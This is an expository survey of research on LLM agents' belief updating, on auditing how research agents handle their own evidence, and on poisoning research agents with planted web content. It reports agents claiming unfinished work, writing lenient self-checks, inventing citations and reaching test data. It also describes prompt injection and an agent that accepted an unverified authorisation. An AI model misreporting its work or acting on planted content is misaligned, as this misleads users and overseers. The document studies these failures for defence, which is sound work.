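Yamin and colleagues used a more direct check that works on a single question. They asked each model for its current probability, the probability of each possible finding about the patient, and its probability given each finding. The average of the probabilities given each finding, weighted by how likely each finding is, should equal the current probability. The models' averages were usually much further off than those of a statistical model trained on real outcomes. But this check tests what the agent expects to believe, and the agent may respond differently when the evidence arrives.

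### Reasoning without new evidence

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three tasks: predicting real events, judging opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and deciding whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It did so with no special instructions, with instructions to question its own view, and with instructions to argue only for that view. That makes 54 setups for step-by-step reasoning and 54 for debate.

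The table shows average scores per reasoning step and the number of setups with a positive score.

| | Step by step: average | Positive | Debate: average | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | −0.01 | 6 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 18 of 18 |

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. If a score of 0.1 per step held throughout, two beliefs that started 10 points apart would be about 26 points apart after ten steps. Telling models to question their own view barely helped. Debate removed the effect in forecasting but not in paper review.

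In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also made worse predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Step-by-step setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those near 0.04 did worse. The models were predicting events after their training cutoff and couldn't look anything up, so they knew little about the outcomes. Without such knowledge, becoming more confident in either direction worsens the Brier score on average. An agent that can search might have better reasons to become more confident. He and colleagues found no link between Martingale Score and accuracy in paper review.

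The judging method could account for some of the positive scores. The judge, GPT-4o, received all the reasoning steps in one list and filled in a probability for each. Its instructions were to consider only the steps up to that point, but it could see the later ones. If its ratings of early steps drift towards the conclusion, high early ratings will tend to be followed by rises. Suppose a rational agent's beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and its changes per step have a standard deviation of 0.1. If each rating includes a fifth of the next change, the agent will score about 0.04, the same as the average in forecasting. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent this.

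The prompt also asked GPT-4o for its own probability as an independent observer, starting with a blank step before any reasoning. The probabilities therefore measure how the reasoning would affect a reader, and the first one is GPT-4o's opinion, not that of the model being tested. Two people given the same task agreed well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but this shows only that different readers react similarly. To test whether the model itself becomes entrenched, a tester could copy the conversation up to the end of each step and ask the model for a probability in each copy.

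### Reacting to laboratory data

The models in that study received no new evidence. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) new evidence over ten rounds. Each model searched for the best combination of components, such as the ligand, base, solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each round, it proposed a batch of experiments and saw the results. The results came from seven existing datasets, so the researchers knew which combinations were best.

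The researchers used two methods to estimate how strongly the model believed that each option, such as a particular ligand, was part of the best combination. GPT-5-mini made one estimate by reading the model's reasoning, and the other came from how often the option appeared in the batch the model proposed. Across the six datasets suited to this analysis, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.76. They weren't independent, because the reasoning often mentioned the final choices. But GPT-5-mini wasn't simply copying those choices, since in 35% of batches an option it had rated highest was missing.

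The Martingale Scores were negative, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. A second measure, from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, also indicated over-updating. It compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no claim with belief b, uncertainty is b(1 − b), and a rational agent's squared changes in belief should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty. An agent that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5 has squared changes of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 but is as uncertain as when it began. A single run like this can happen by chance, but a surplus of movement over many runs is a sign of over-updating. Akke and colleagues found a surplus in every version of the task, including one that disguised the chemistry as a choice among objects such as cars and trees.

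### Correcting for noise in the measurements

Random errors in measuring beliefs can make a rational agent seem to over-update. If the judge happens to rate a belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower because it makes a fresh error, and this looks like a fall from a high belief. If the errors are independent, a rational agent's expected slope is:

−(variance of the errors) / (variance of true beliefs + variance of the errors)

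Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for the true beliefs and 0.1 for the errors. The slope is then −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2, even though the agent updated correctly. Such errors also add twice their variance to the surplus movement at every step.

Noise like this can only lower the slope, so it can't by itself explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. The true scores might be higher.

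Akke and colleagues removed the bias by bringing in the belief from one step earlier. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are three successive measurements, their corrected score is:

Covariance of (b₃ − b₂) with b₁ / Covariance of b₂ with b₁

The error in b₁ is unrelated to the errors in b₂ and b₃, so it no longer creates a false link between a belief and the change that follows. The researchers tested the correction on a simulated rational agent with added noise. The ordinary slope was −0.035, while the corrected slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The language models' slopes remained negative after the correction.

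The simulation's noise was independent from step to step, as the correction assumes. A judge may make similar errors in neighbouring steps, for instance by repeatedly overrating a ligand that the model discusses at length. If half of each error carries over to the next step, the correction removes only about half of the bias. A tester can check how long errors last by having the judge rate each step several times and comparing its average rating with a probability that the model itself states.

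Even a real negative slope has more than one possible cause. The judge's estimates were overconfident compared with the true results, which could by itself produce a negative slope. Deliberate exploration could also look like over-updating. If an agent tests one ligand in the first round and another in the second, the belief inferred from its choices will shift between them even if its opinion of both stays the same. The first update was about three times as large as later ones, but this isn't a fault in itself, since the first results are usually the most informative.

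### Choices that stay close to earlier examples

Akke and colleagues link over-updating to what they call context-stickiness, a tendency to base choices on examples already in the context window. The reasoning models proposed combinations that differed little from ones they had tested. Only one of the study's six statistical strategies stayed closer to its tested combinations, and it changes a single component of the best combination so far.

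This wasn't because the models had decided against exploring. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning, and they usually followed these plans by selecting at least one of the options they had named. But when a model expressed a stronger intention to explore, its choices were no rarer and no further from earlier ones. Instructing the models to consider every candidate also made no difference. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty helped somewhat.

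The researchers then removed the table of past results from the prompt of the agents that had this tool. The tool could still learn from the results, but the model no longer saw them. These agents chose uncertain candidates about as often as Thompson sampling, a standard strategy that explores by acting on randomly drawn plausible estimates. Part of this change may have come from the tool, because agents that can't see the data have to rely on its recommendations, and the researchers had also switched off the filters that let agents exclude candidates. Removing the table had no clear effect on how good the results were.

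The experiment is good evidence that visible examples lead agents to choose similar candidates. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because an agent could judge every candidate correctly and still prefer to stay near a good one. This tendency to stay near examples could also be mistaken for ignoring evidence. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, models did no worse with shuffled experimental results, but Akke and colleagues point out that the models could still see the same examples.

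### When each error occurs

Akke and colleagues suggest that their findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues because models become entrenched when they reason from prior knowledge without new data, and over-update when data fill their context.

Some evidence supports part of this account. In the disguised version of the laboratory task, the models had no useful prior knowledge, and they over-updated about as much as in the version with full chemical names. So prior knowledge didn't prevent over-updating once the models had data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also treats belief change without new evidence as a separate problem, tracking how a model's probabilities shift as it conditions on its own output. But the two studies used different models, tasks, judges and formulas, and any of these could have contributed to the opposite signs.

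Akke and colleagues also cite *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models overreact when they have data but no prior knowledge, but its results are more mixed. In one task, models saw 40 values of a fluctuating quantity and predicted the next ones. Smaller models expected each movement to last longer than it would, but larger ones were close to correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro also correctly answered all ten of the study's questions about judging probabilities. These models are old, but the results suggest that having data without prior knowledge isn't enough to make a model overreact.

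Tests with known probabilities are more informative, because they show how far each belief should have moved. Samanta and colleagues showed seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a rational observer who began with no idea of the bias would put the chance of heads on the next flip at 76/102, or about 75%. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

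The prompt's wording may have exaggerated the larger models' error. It asked them to predict the next flip, and the researchers read the probability of the answer "heads". A sensible person who thinks heads has a 75% chance will predict heads every time. A model that does the same puts nearly all its probability on one answer, even though its estimate of the coin's bias may be accurate. Asking for the chance of heads would distinguish this behavior from a wrong estimate. The smaller models also behaved differently when they saw all the flips in one prompt, so a tester should present the same evidence both ways.

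In Sobotka and colleagues' games, updating weakened as data accumulated. In one game, the model played repeated rounds against an opponent of one of two types and had to work out which. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A should double the odds on the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. The researchers compared the change in the model's log-odds with the correct change, using a correlation from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). That paper had found that among models without instruction training, larger ones updated more consistently. A correlation can't show whether updates are the right size, so Sobotka and colleagues also fitted a slope, where 1 is ideal.

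The slope for beliefs that classifiers read from Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity was about 1 in early rounds and fell below 1 later. The correlation for internal beliefs had fallen to less than half its starting value by round 10, and it fell even sooner in a poker game and a word game. The models' stated beliefs followed the evidence less well from the start and also got worse.

These prompts were short, so a model can lose track of evidence long before its context window is full. The classifiers recovered the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in between, which suggests that the model had retained less of the middle of the history. The classifiers might have made the decline look larger than it was. Log-odds keep growing as evidence accumulates, and a classifier that levels off near certainty would show shrinking updates even if the model's belief kept moving.

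In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B what kind of hand its poker opponent held. After the opponent acted, the model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. The model also gave weak "trash" hands a 17% probability, when the correct figure was 66%, because it neglected the base rate of weak hands, which are much more common than strong ones.

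The researchers describe this as belief inertia because the changes were about the same size whatever the evidence. Random variation between answers could produce a similar pattern. Asking for the probability twice with no new evidence would show how much of the movement was noise.

Models therefore don't always over-update on data in context. They may give a new item too much weight when they have little other evidence, and too little once it is one entry in a long history. This would explain the large first update in the laboratory task and the fading updates in the games, but not why the larger models became too confident about the coin, unless the wording of the question caused it.

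The pump case suggests a direct test. The agent estimates the chance that a firm has doubled its output, for a real firm it knows from training and for an invented one. In some runs it only reasons about the question, and in others it reads independent reports from websites whose reliability the tester has stated. If the websites are like those in the earlier worked example, each report should triple the odds. If entrenchment comes from prior knowledge, it should appear when the agent reasons about the real firm but not the invented one. If over-updating comes from the data, each report should more than triple the odds for both firms. Placing the same report near the start of some runs and after many other reports in the rest would show whether it has less effect when it comes later.

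## Auditing how a research agent handles its own evidence

A research agent also produces its own evidence by running searches, calculations and experiments. It can ignore or misread these results even when nobody has planted a false document. The final answer may not reveal the mistake, because an agent can overlook a result and still answer correctly. To find such mistakes, an auditor has to read the trace, the record of what the agent wrote, did and saw at each step.

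### Labelling and linking the steps

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) turns this reading into a repeatable procedure. The auditor first labels each step. A hypothesis is a claim the agent could still revise, a test is an action taken to get information about it, and evidence is what the test returns. A judgement is the agent's interpretation of the evidence, an update replaces one hypothesis with another, and a commitment settles on an answer. The auditor then links each step to the earlier steps it draws on, and quotes the trace to support each link.

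Suppose the purchasing manager's agent has to find out whether a pump firm can deliver by June:

| Step | What happens | Label | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes that the second line is probably running, so the firm can deliver by June | Hypothesis | – |
| 2 | It looks up the firm's latest filing | Test | 1 |
| 3 | The filing lists one line in operation | Evidence | 2 |
| 4 | It searches for the firm's job adverts | Test | 1 |
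| 5 | The firm is hiring 40 machine operators | Evidence | 4 |
| 6 | The agent writes that the hiring fits a second line | Judgement | 1, 5 |
| 7 | It recommends the firm for a June delivery | Commitment | 6 |

The agent found the filing in step 3, but no later step uses it, even though it contradicts the agent's hypothesis. A careful agent would have noticed the conflict, then either updated the hypothesis or checked whether the filing was out of date. The links also reveal faults such as an untested hypothesis or a contradiction that the agent notices but doesn't resolve.

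Ríos-García and colleagues give an example of an unresolved contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a chemical compound from its spectrum. It simulated the spectrum of its best guess. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The model wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", and then submitted that compound as its answer, explaining that simulations can have errors.

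### How often agents ignored their own results

The study covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. The figures on reasoning come from just 626 traces, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled and linked. The agent ignored evidence in 68% of these traces. It revised a hypothesis that evidence had refuted in 26%, and used several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

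A single unused result is enough to flag a trace, so the 68% figure doesn't mean that agents ignored most of their evidence. If an agent uses each result 90% of the time, a trace with ten results has a 65% chance of containing an unused one. The measure therefore penalises agents that run more tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, yet it ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. (These figures come from a table that roughly matches the overall rates, but the text beside it gives different figures.) An auditor should instead report the share of results that the agent never used.

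The 26% is also hard to interpret because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. A better measure would be the share of contradictions that led to a revision. In the same table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after a refutation in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, so it may have responded to contradictions more often than not.

The labelling method probably raised the count of ignored evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added links within overlapping windows of 20 messages, so a result that an agent used 30 messages later could look unused. It was also instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and to label every tool response as evidence, even the output of a routine file operation. Labelling routine output as evidence may be why the rate of ignored evidence was higher in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%).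 Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels and links, but they seem to have judged only the existing links, which wouldn't reveal missing ones.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses can't fix these habits. In their statistical model of task success, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for only 1.5%. But they compared just two simple harnesses and labelled traces from only one. The 1.5% therefore measures only how much the choice between those two affected success. The study didn't test whether a harness designed to track evidence would reduce the number of ignored results.

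Another of their experiments is better evidence that agents struggle to recover from bad reasoning. They started agents partway through failed attempts at tasks that agents normally solved 20–80% of the time. In the two chemistry domains that most required testing hypotheses, agents that resumed near the end of a failed attempt succeeded at most 12% of the time.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

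A trace audit can show that an agent didn't use a result, but not why. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) investigated the reason in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, using simulated organisms whose workings they knew completely. Each organism had 20 genes with invented names and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could run up to 31 experiments, changing genes or signals and observing three traits. It then had to name the fault before choosing a change to make the organism healthy.

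All seven models were better at repair than at diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus identified the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. An agent can repair an organism without understanding it because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for the fault.

Missing evidence explains few of the wrong diagnoses. The available experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms in the full study. In 43 organisms, a different fault also fitted the first observations, but an experiment could provide evidence against it. The agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, yet they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

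Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models recorded sets of experiments and asked them to choose between two possible faults. The models chose correctly in 88–100% of cases when they also saw what each fault predicted for every experiment, but in only 51–74% when they didn't. Since they almost never answered "undetermined", guessing would have scored about 50%. When the models saw a single result and the predictions, they nearly always gave up a hypothesis that the result refuted. Their errors therefore came mainly from often being unable to work out what each fault predicted, and so which fault a result counted against, rather than from stubbornness.

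The models also read too much into uninformative results. When the two faults predicted almost the same reading, the models recognised in only 30–53% of cases that the result favoured neither fault. This tendency might contribute to the over-updating that Akke and colleagues found in laboratory tasks.

Step 6 of the pump trace contains the same mistake. The firm would advertise for machine operators whether its second line was already running or about to open. If the adverts are equally likely either way, they shouldn't change the agent's belief about which is true. An audit that looked only for unused results would miss this, because the agent did use the adverts. The auditor should also write down what each rival hypothesis predicts for each test. A current filing would list two lines if the second were running and one if it weren't, so the agent ignored its most informative result, the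 filing, and relied on the adverts, which gave it almost no evidence.

Agents that pushed the faulty component both up and down named it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% when they pushed it in only one direction. But an agent that already suspected the right component may have been more likely to test it thoroughly, so the second test may not have caused the success. The models tested are also older than the best models of late 2026, and we can't infer from invented gene networks how often agents make this mistake in real biology.

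### Self-checks that pass too easily

Newer agents also mishandle evidence on longer projects. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and specified what each follow-up had to achieve. Nine agents each attempted all 15, and none of the 135 submissions met every condition. Of these submissions, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 submissions the agent's paper didn't match its code, in 85 it reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 it claimed work that the agent hadn't done.

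A submission failed the check if it failed any one item. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 90% of the items but passed on only 4 of its 15 papers. GPT-6-Astra did best, with 11 passes, but it was also the judge. Scientists who reviewed some of the other agents' papers agreed with the judge on whether each had met its goal. But they answered questions about goals, weaknesses and quality, so their answers don't directly test the integrity verdicts.

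Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 submissions and found lenient self-verification in 58. In these, the agent took a limited check as proof that it had finished the whole task, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the same script. The checker showed 41 of 41 runs as complete, although four planned experiments had never run.

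The checker and the script shared an origin, so their agreement was no evidence that the agent had followed its plan. An auditor should list the required experiments from the original instructions and compare that list with the results. Giving the job to another agent helps only if that agent also works from the original instructions. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) pairs each working agent with a critic that starts with a fresh context and, where possible, runs on a different model.

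In 34 of the 64 submissions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of continuing to work. The agent failed to finish the task in these cases, but when it admitted the shortfall, it was being honest about its evidence. An auditor should count such cases separately from false claims of completed work.

### Tracing claims in the finished report

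A claim can lose its support anywhere between the first source and the final report. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks three links: whether the cited source supports the idea, whether the code implements the idea, and whether the experiment supports the conclusion. The second link is broken if an agent tests a replacement for a model but reports the result as the effect of adding something to the model.

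XCIENTIST's developers audited it and three other systems. In 344 checks of the other three, they found 14 confirmed mismatches and 172 claims they couldn't verify from the records. In 362 checks of XCIENTIST, they found 3 mismatches and 26 unverifiable claims. Reporting only a combined failure rate would make the other systems look wrong half the time, when the usual problem was missing records.

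*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures for a report as a whole: the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source, the share of citations that support their claims, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses, and the time an expert needs to check a claim. It cites a study in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across research systems. Ordinary logs are not enough for these measures, because a log can show that an agent opened a page without showing which claim the page supports.

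Another agent can do much of the auditing if it has complete records. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), an audit agent looked for errors that the researchers had inserted into records of the system's work. It scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that falls if the auditor misses errors or raises false alarms. People who could question the audit agent reported these errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code. However, inserted errors may be easier to find than errors an agent makes itself, and part of the advantage over people with only the paper and code may come from the audit agent's access to fuller records.

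### Invented and retracted references

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten models and agents, mostly from 2025. It counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3–13% of addresses were invented, though a few may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

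Deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for models that simply searched the web. The gap comes from one product, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and accounted for nearly three-quarters of all those the agents invented. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, under 1% of the addresses in their final answers were confirmed dead. But a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

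Invented references are also reaching published papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a *Lancet* study that found 4,046 of them in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Invented references tend to cluster in the same papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 in 50 AI survey papers, all in four of those papers. An auditor who finds one invented reference should therefore check every other reference in the report.

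Retracted papers are harder to notice because they are real, and their text may give no sign of the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without web access on 161 well-known retracted articles. Each model classified more than 80% of them as not retracted. The models also very rarely classified a sound article as retracted, so their answer was almost always "not retracted". An agent has to look up an article's status, because it cannot rely on memory or careful reading to reveal a retraction.

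*Dead Science Walking* (2026) reports that in one study, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. The paper proposes a score for research agents:

Score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction doesn't lower the score. But a report with one bad citation among 50 scores 0.98, even if its main conclusion depends on that citation. To measure how the bad citation affects the report's conclusions, a tester can use the same check as for other withdrawn evidence, which is to tell the agent about the retraction and see whether it drops only the conclusions that have no other support.

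### When checking the result is enough

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's handling of evidence matters if its result is right. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that it does, because how an agent reaches a result determines whether the result is justified. An agent that ignores contrary evidence and happens to be right may fail on the next problem, and a score based only on answers wouldn't reveal that risk.

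The opposing view is that an independent check can justify a result however the agent reached it. The clearest case is a computer-checked proof, where a program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The proof passes or fails regardless of whether the agent reasoned carefully or guessed. Reading a trace is a weaker check, because the reasoning an agent writes down may not be what produced its answer. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest training models on the quality of their reasoning, but this could also teach a model to write convincing traces without changing how it reaches its answers.

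For proofs, the opposing view is right. But Queen and colleagues point out that most scientific tasks have no verifier this strong, and weaker checks leave more for an audit to do:

| Kind of research | What checking the result can show | What still needs an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement means what people intended |
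| Predictive model | The model is accurate on new data | Whether the agent had already seen those data |
| Repair or treatment | It works under the tested conditions | Whether the agent's explanation is right |
| Literature review or urgent forecast | Very little before someone has to act | The whole path from sources to conclusion |

Queen and colleagues encountered the problem described in the second row. Their audit agents found that the system had gained access to test data while developing a model, so a good test score would have meant little. The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked that access and reran the affected work.

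A successful test of a repair may be enough if people only need this one system to work. If they plan to use the agent's explanation to fix other systems, they need to know whether the agent found the real fault, which Gogleva's agents often hadn't.

The pump case belongs in the last row. The manager will learn whether the firm delivers by June, but she has to place the order before then. Until the pumps arrive, her only protection is to check whether the agent used the filing.

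## Judging the risk of manipulation in use

The MisKnow-Agent tests and Robinson and colleagues' study both measured susceptibility, meaning how often an agent goes wrong once someone misleads it. In the MisKnow-Agent tests, the conclusion of a single false document appeared in 54.7% of reports, but the researchers supplied such a document for every task. Robinson and colleagues' harmful advisers likewise spoke before every decision. In most weeks, nobody may be trying to mislead a purchasing manager's agent about pump firms, so the 54.7% figure doesn't mean that half of its reports will be wrong.

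The risk in use also depends on how often the agent meets misleading content, what it may do without confirmation, and whether anyone catches its errors in time. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how often an agent met misleading content separately from how often it then repeated it. The study gave a research agent 460 questions about supplements in a simulation where some search results mentioned a nonexistent compound. When the agent received such a result, its report named the compound 46.5% of the time. But it received one for only 21.5% of questions, so 10% of all reports named the compound.

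### A worked estimate

Suppose the manager's agent reads 50 documents for each report. One document in 100 is misleading, and the agent adopts a false conclusion from half of the misleading documents it reads. Each document then has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance of causing an error. If the documents are independent, the chance of at least one false conclusion in a report is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^50 ≈ 0.22

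The same agent would have a 2.5% chance of error if one document in 1,000 were misleading, and a 92% chance if one in 10 were. A tester who knows only that the agent adopts half of the false conclusions it reads can't tell which risk applies.

The risk also depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose 30% of the reports with a false conclusion would lead to a wrong order. If the agent places orders itself, about 6.7% of tasks end in a wrong order. If the manager reviews each report first and catches half of these mistakes, the figure falls to 3.3%. A second agent that is half as susceptible, but orders without review, would place a wrong order in 3.5% of tasks. A manager who compared only susceptibility would choose the second agent, although the first is slightly safer when its reports are reviewed.

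### When the documents aren't independent

Misleading documents tend to cluster, because people plant them on subjects where they have something to gain. Suppose one task in 20 concerns such a subject and has 10 misleading documents among its 50, while the other tasks have none. The overall share of misleading documents is still one in 100, but the risk is very different:

| | Chance of error, all tasks | Chance of error, targeted subject |
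|---|---|---|
| Misleading documents spread evenly | 22% | – |
| Clustered, and the agent judges each one separately | 5% | over 99% |
| Clustered, but all make one claim, which the agent accepts or rejects once | 2.5% | 50% |

Clustering lowers the average because the errors fall on fewer tasks. This is no comfort to a manager whose task is one of them.

The last row is closest to what Zhu and colleagues found. If each false document had an independent 54.7% chance of misleading the agent, three would succeed 91% of the time and five would succeed 98% of the time. The actual rates were only 61.0% and 58.3%. The agents may not have retrieved every document, but that alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Some false claims seem to convince an agent after one document, while others fail however many documents repeat them. A tester should therefore measure the effect of several documents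 directly instead of calculating it from the effect of one.

Errors can also be linked across tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that different questions on the same subject often led an agent to the same user-written page. One research agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 of its questions comparing two products. If a company commissions 100 reports on one subject, it might get no errors for months and then the same error in dozens of reports. A second report from the same agent is a poor check on the first, since both may depend on the same page.

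### False content and hidden instructions

Developers already work hard on a related problem, prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes it as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something its user didn't ask for. The false market report in the pump case contains no instructions. If an agent believes the report, it is still doing what the manager asked, which is to compare four firms.

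A defence against hidden instructions can therefore miss false content. A filter that looks for commands would find none in the market report, and a model trained to treat web pages as information rather than orders would still treat the report as information. A good result on a prompt injection test is thus weak evidence that an agent would reject false documents like those in MisKnow-Agent.

Filters also struggle with the more developed forms of prompt injection. According to OpenAI, these now resemble the ways people deceive each other, and detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do. Harm requires both a way to influence the agent and an action that is dangerous in that situation. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check asks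 the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. OpenAI reports that the model refuses most of the attempts the company knows of before they reach this check. This is the company's account of its own product, and it can't include attempts that nobody noticed.

How much damage a deceived agent can do depends on what it can access. OpenAI's examples range from recommending a poor apartment to sharing someone's bank statements. A confirmation step suits the bank statements, because the user can see that private data is about to be shared and stop it. It does little to prevent a poor apartment recommendation. In the pump case, the agent sends a report to the person who asked for it, and she places the order herself. Asking her to confirm the order wouldn't help much if the false output figure had already persuaded her.

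Some messages fall between the two kinds, such as a false claim that somebody has given permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an agent took another agent's unverified message as authorisation. A test of vigilance should include claims about permission as well as claims about the world, and should record whether the agent checks a claimed permission with someone who can grant it.

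### How much agents rely on pages anyone can write

The hardest number to find for the worked estimate is the share of misleading documents. Researchers have more often measured how many of an agent's sources are pages that the public can write or edit, because this is easier. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions to five research agents, on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. They counted pages from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. For the two commercial products, they could see only the pages that the reports cited.

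| | Share of pages retrieved | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | – | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | – | 0.4% |

These percentages don't describe research in general, because the researchers chose subjects on which people often want other users' advice. On weight-loss supplements, the open systems hardly ever returned to the same user-written page. A user-written page also isn't necessarily a bad source, since a forum may well be the best place to learn how to cancel a contract. The count leaves out company blogs and other sites where interested parties publish. OpenAI's low figure could mean its agent avoids forums, or only that it reads them without citing them.

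In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI search services, which answer questions from web pages and cite those pages. The 20 most-cited sites supplied 20.5% to 70.8% of citations, depending on the service. The researchers then published posts about ten harmless subjects they had invented and asked the services about these subjects daily for a week. The services cited the posts in 32.4% of 2,100 responses, though the rate ranged from zero for one subject to 58% for another.

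Existing coverage of a subject seems to offer some protection. In an earlier round, details the researchers had made up appeared in 32.2% of responses about an invented engineering concept, but in only 3.5% of responses about whether AI will replace junior programmers, a question many people had already written about. Liu and colleagues note that the two subjects differed in other ways, so coverage may not explain the whole gap. Some services also kept citing posts for days after the researchers had deleted them, so removing a false page doesn't end the exposure at once.

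In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) looked only at subjects with little reliable coverage. They published one page on each of 56 such subjects, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of responses, and only 26.8% of those included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped slightly at most.

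Both studies asked directly about the planted subject, so their rates are far higher than a user would see across ordinary questions. But they do suggest that the risk is greatest for subjects few people have written about, such as whether a particular pump firm has opened its second line. A figure based on popular subjects would therefore probably understate the manager's risk.

A tester can estimate an agent's exposure to misleading pages by saving the pages it reads on real tasks and checking a random sample. The sample has to be large. If none of 300 pages is misleading, the true share is probably below 1%, but a share of 1% was enough to produce the 22% risk in the worked estimate. Because misleading pages cluster, the tester should also sample each important subject separately. To measure how often people catch errors, the tester can insert known false claims into some draft reports,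 count how many the usual reviewers find, and withdraw the drafts before anyone relies on them.

### Documented cases of planted content

Some companies are already trying to influence what AI systems recommend. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that sellers of peptides, which some people take hoping to improve their health, had been spamming a Reddit forum to influence AI recommendations. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported similar attempts and changed their moderation practices.

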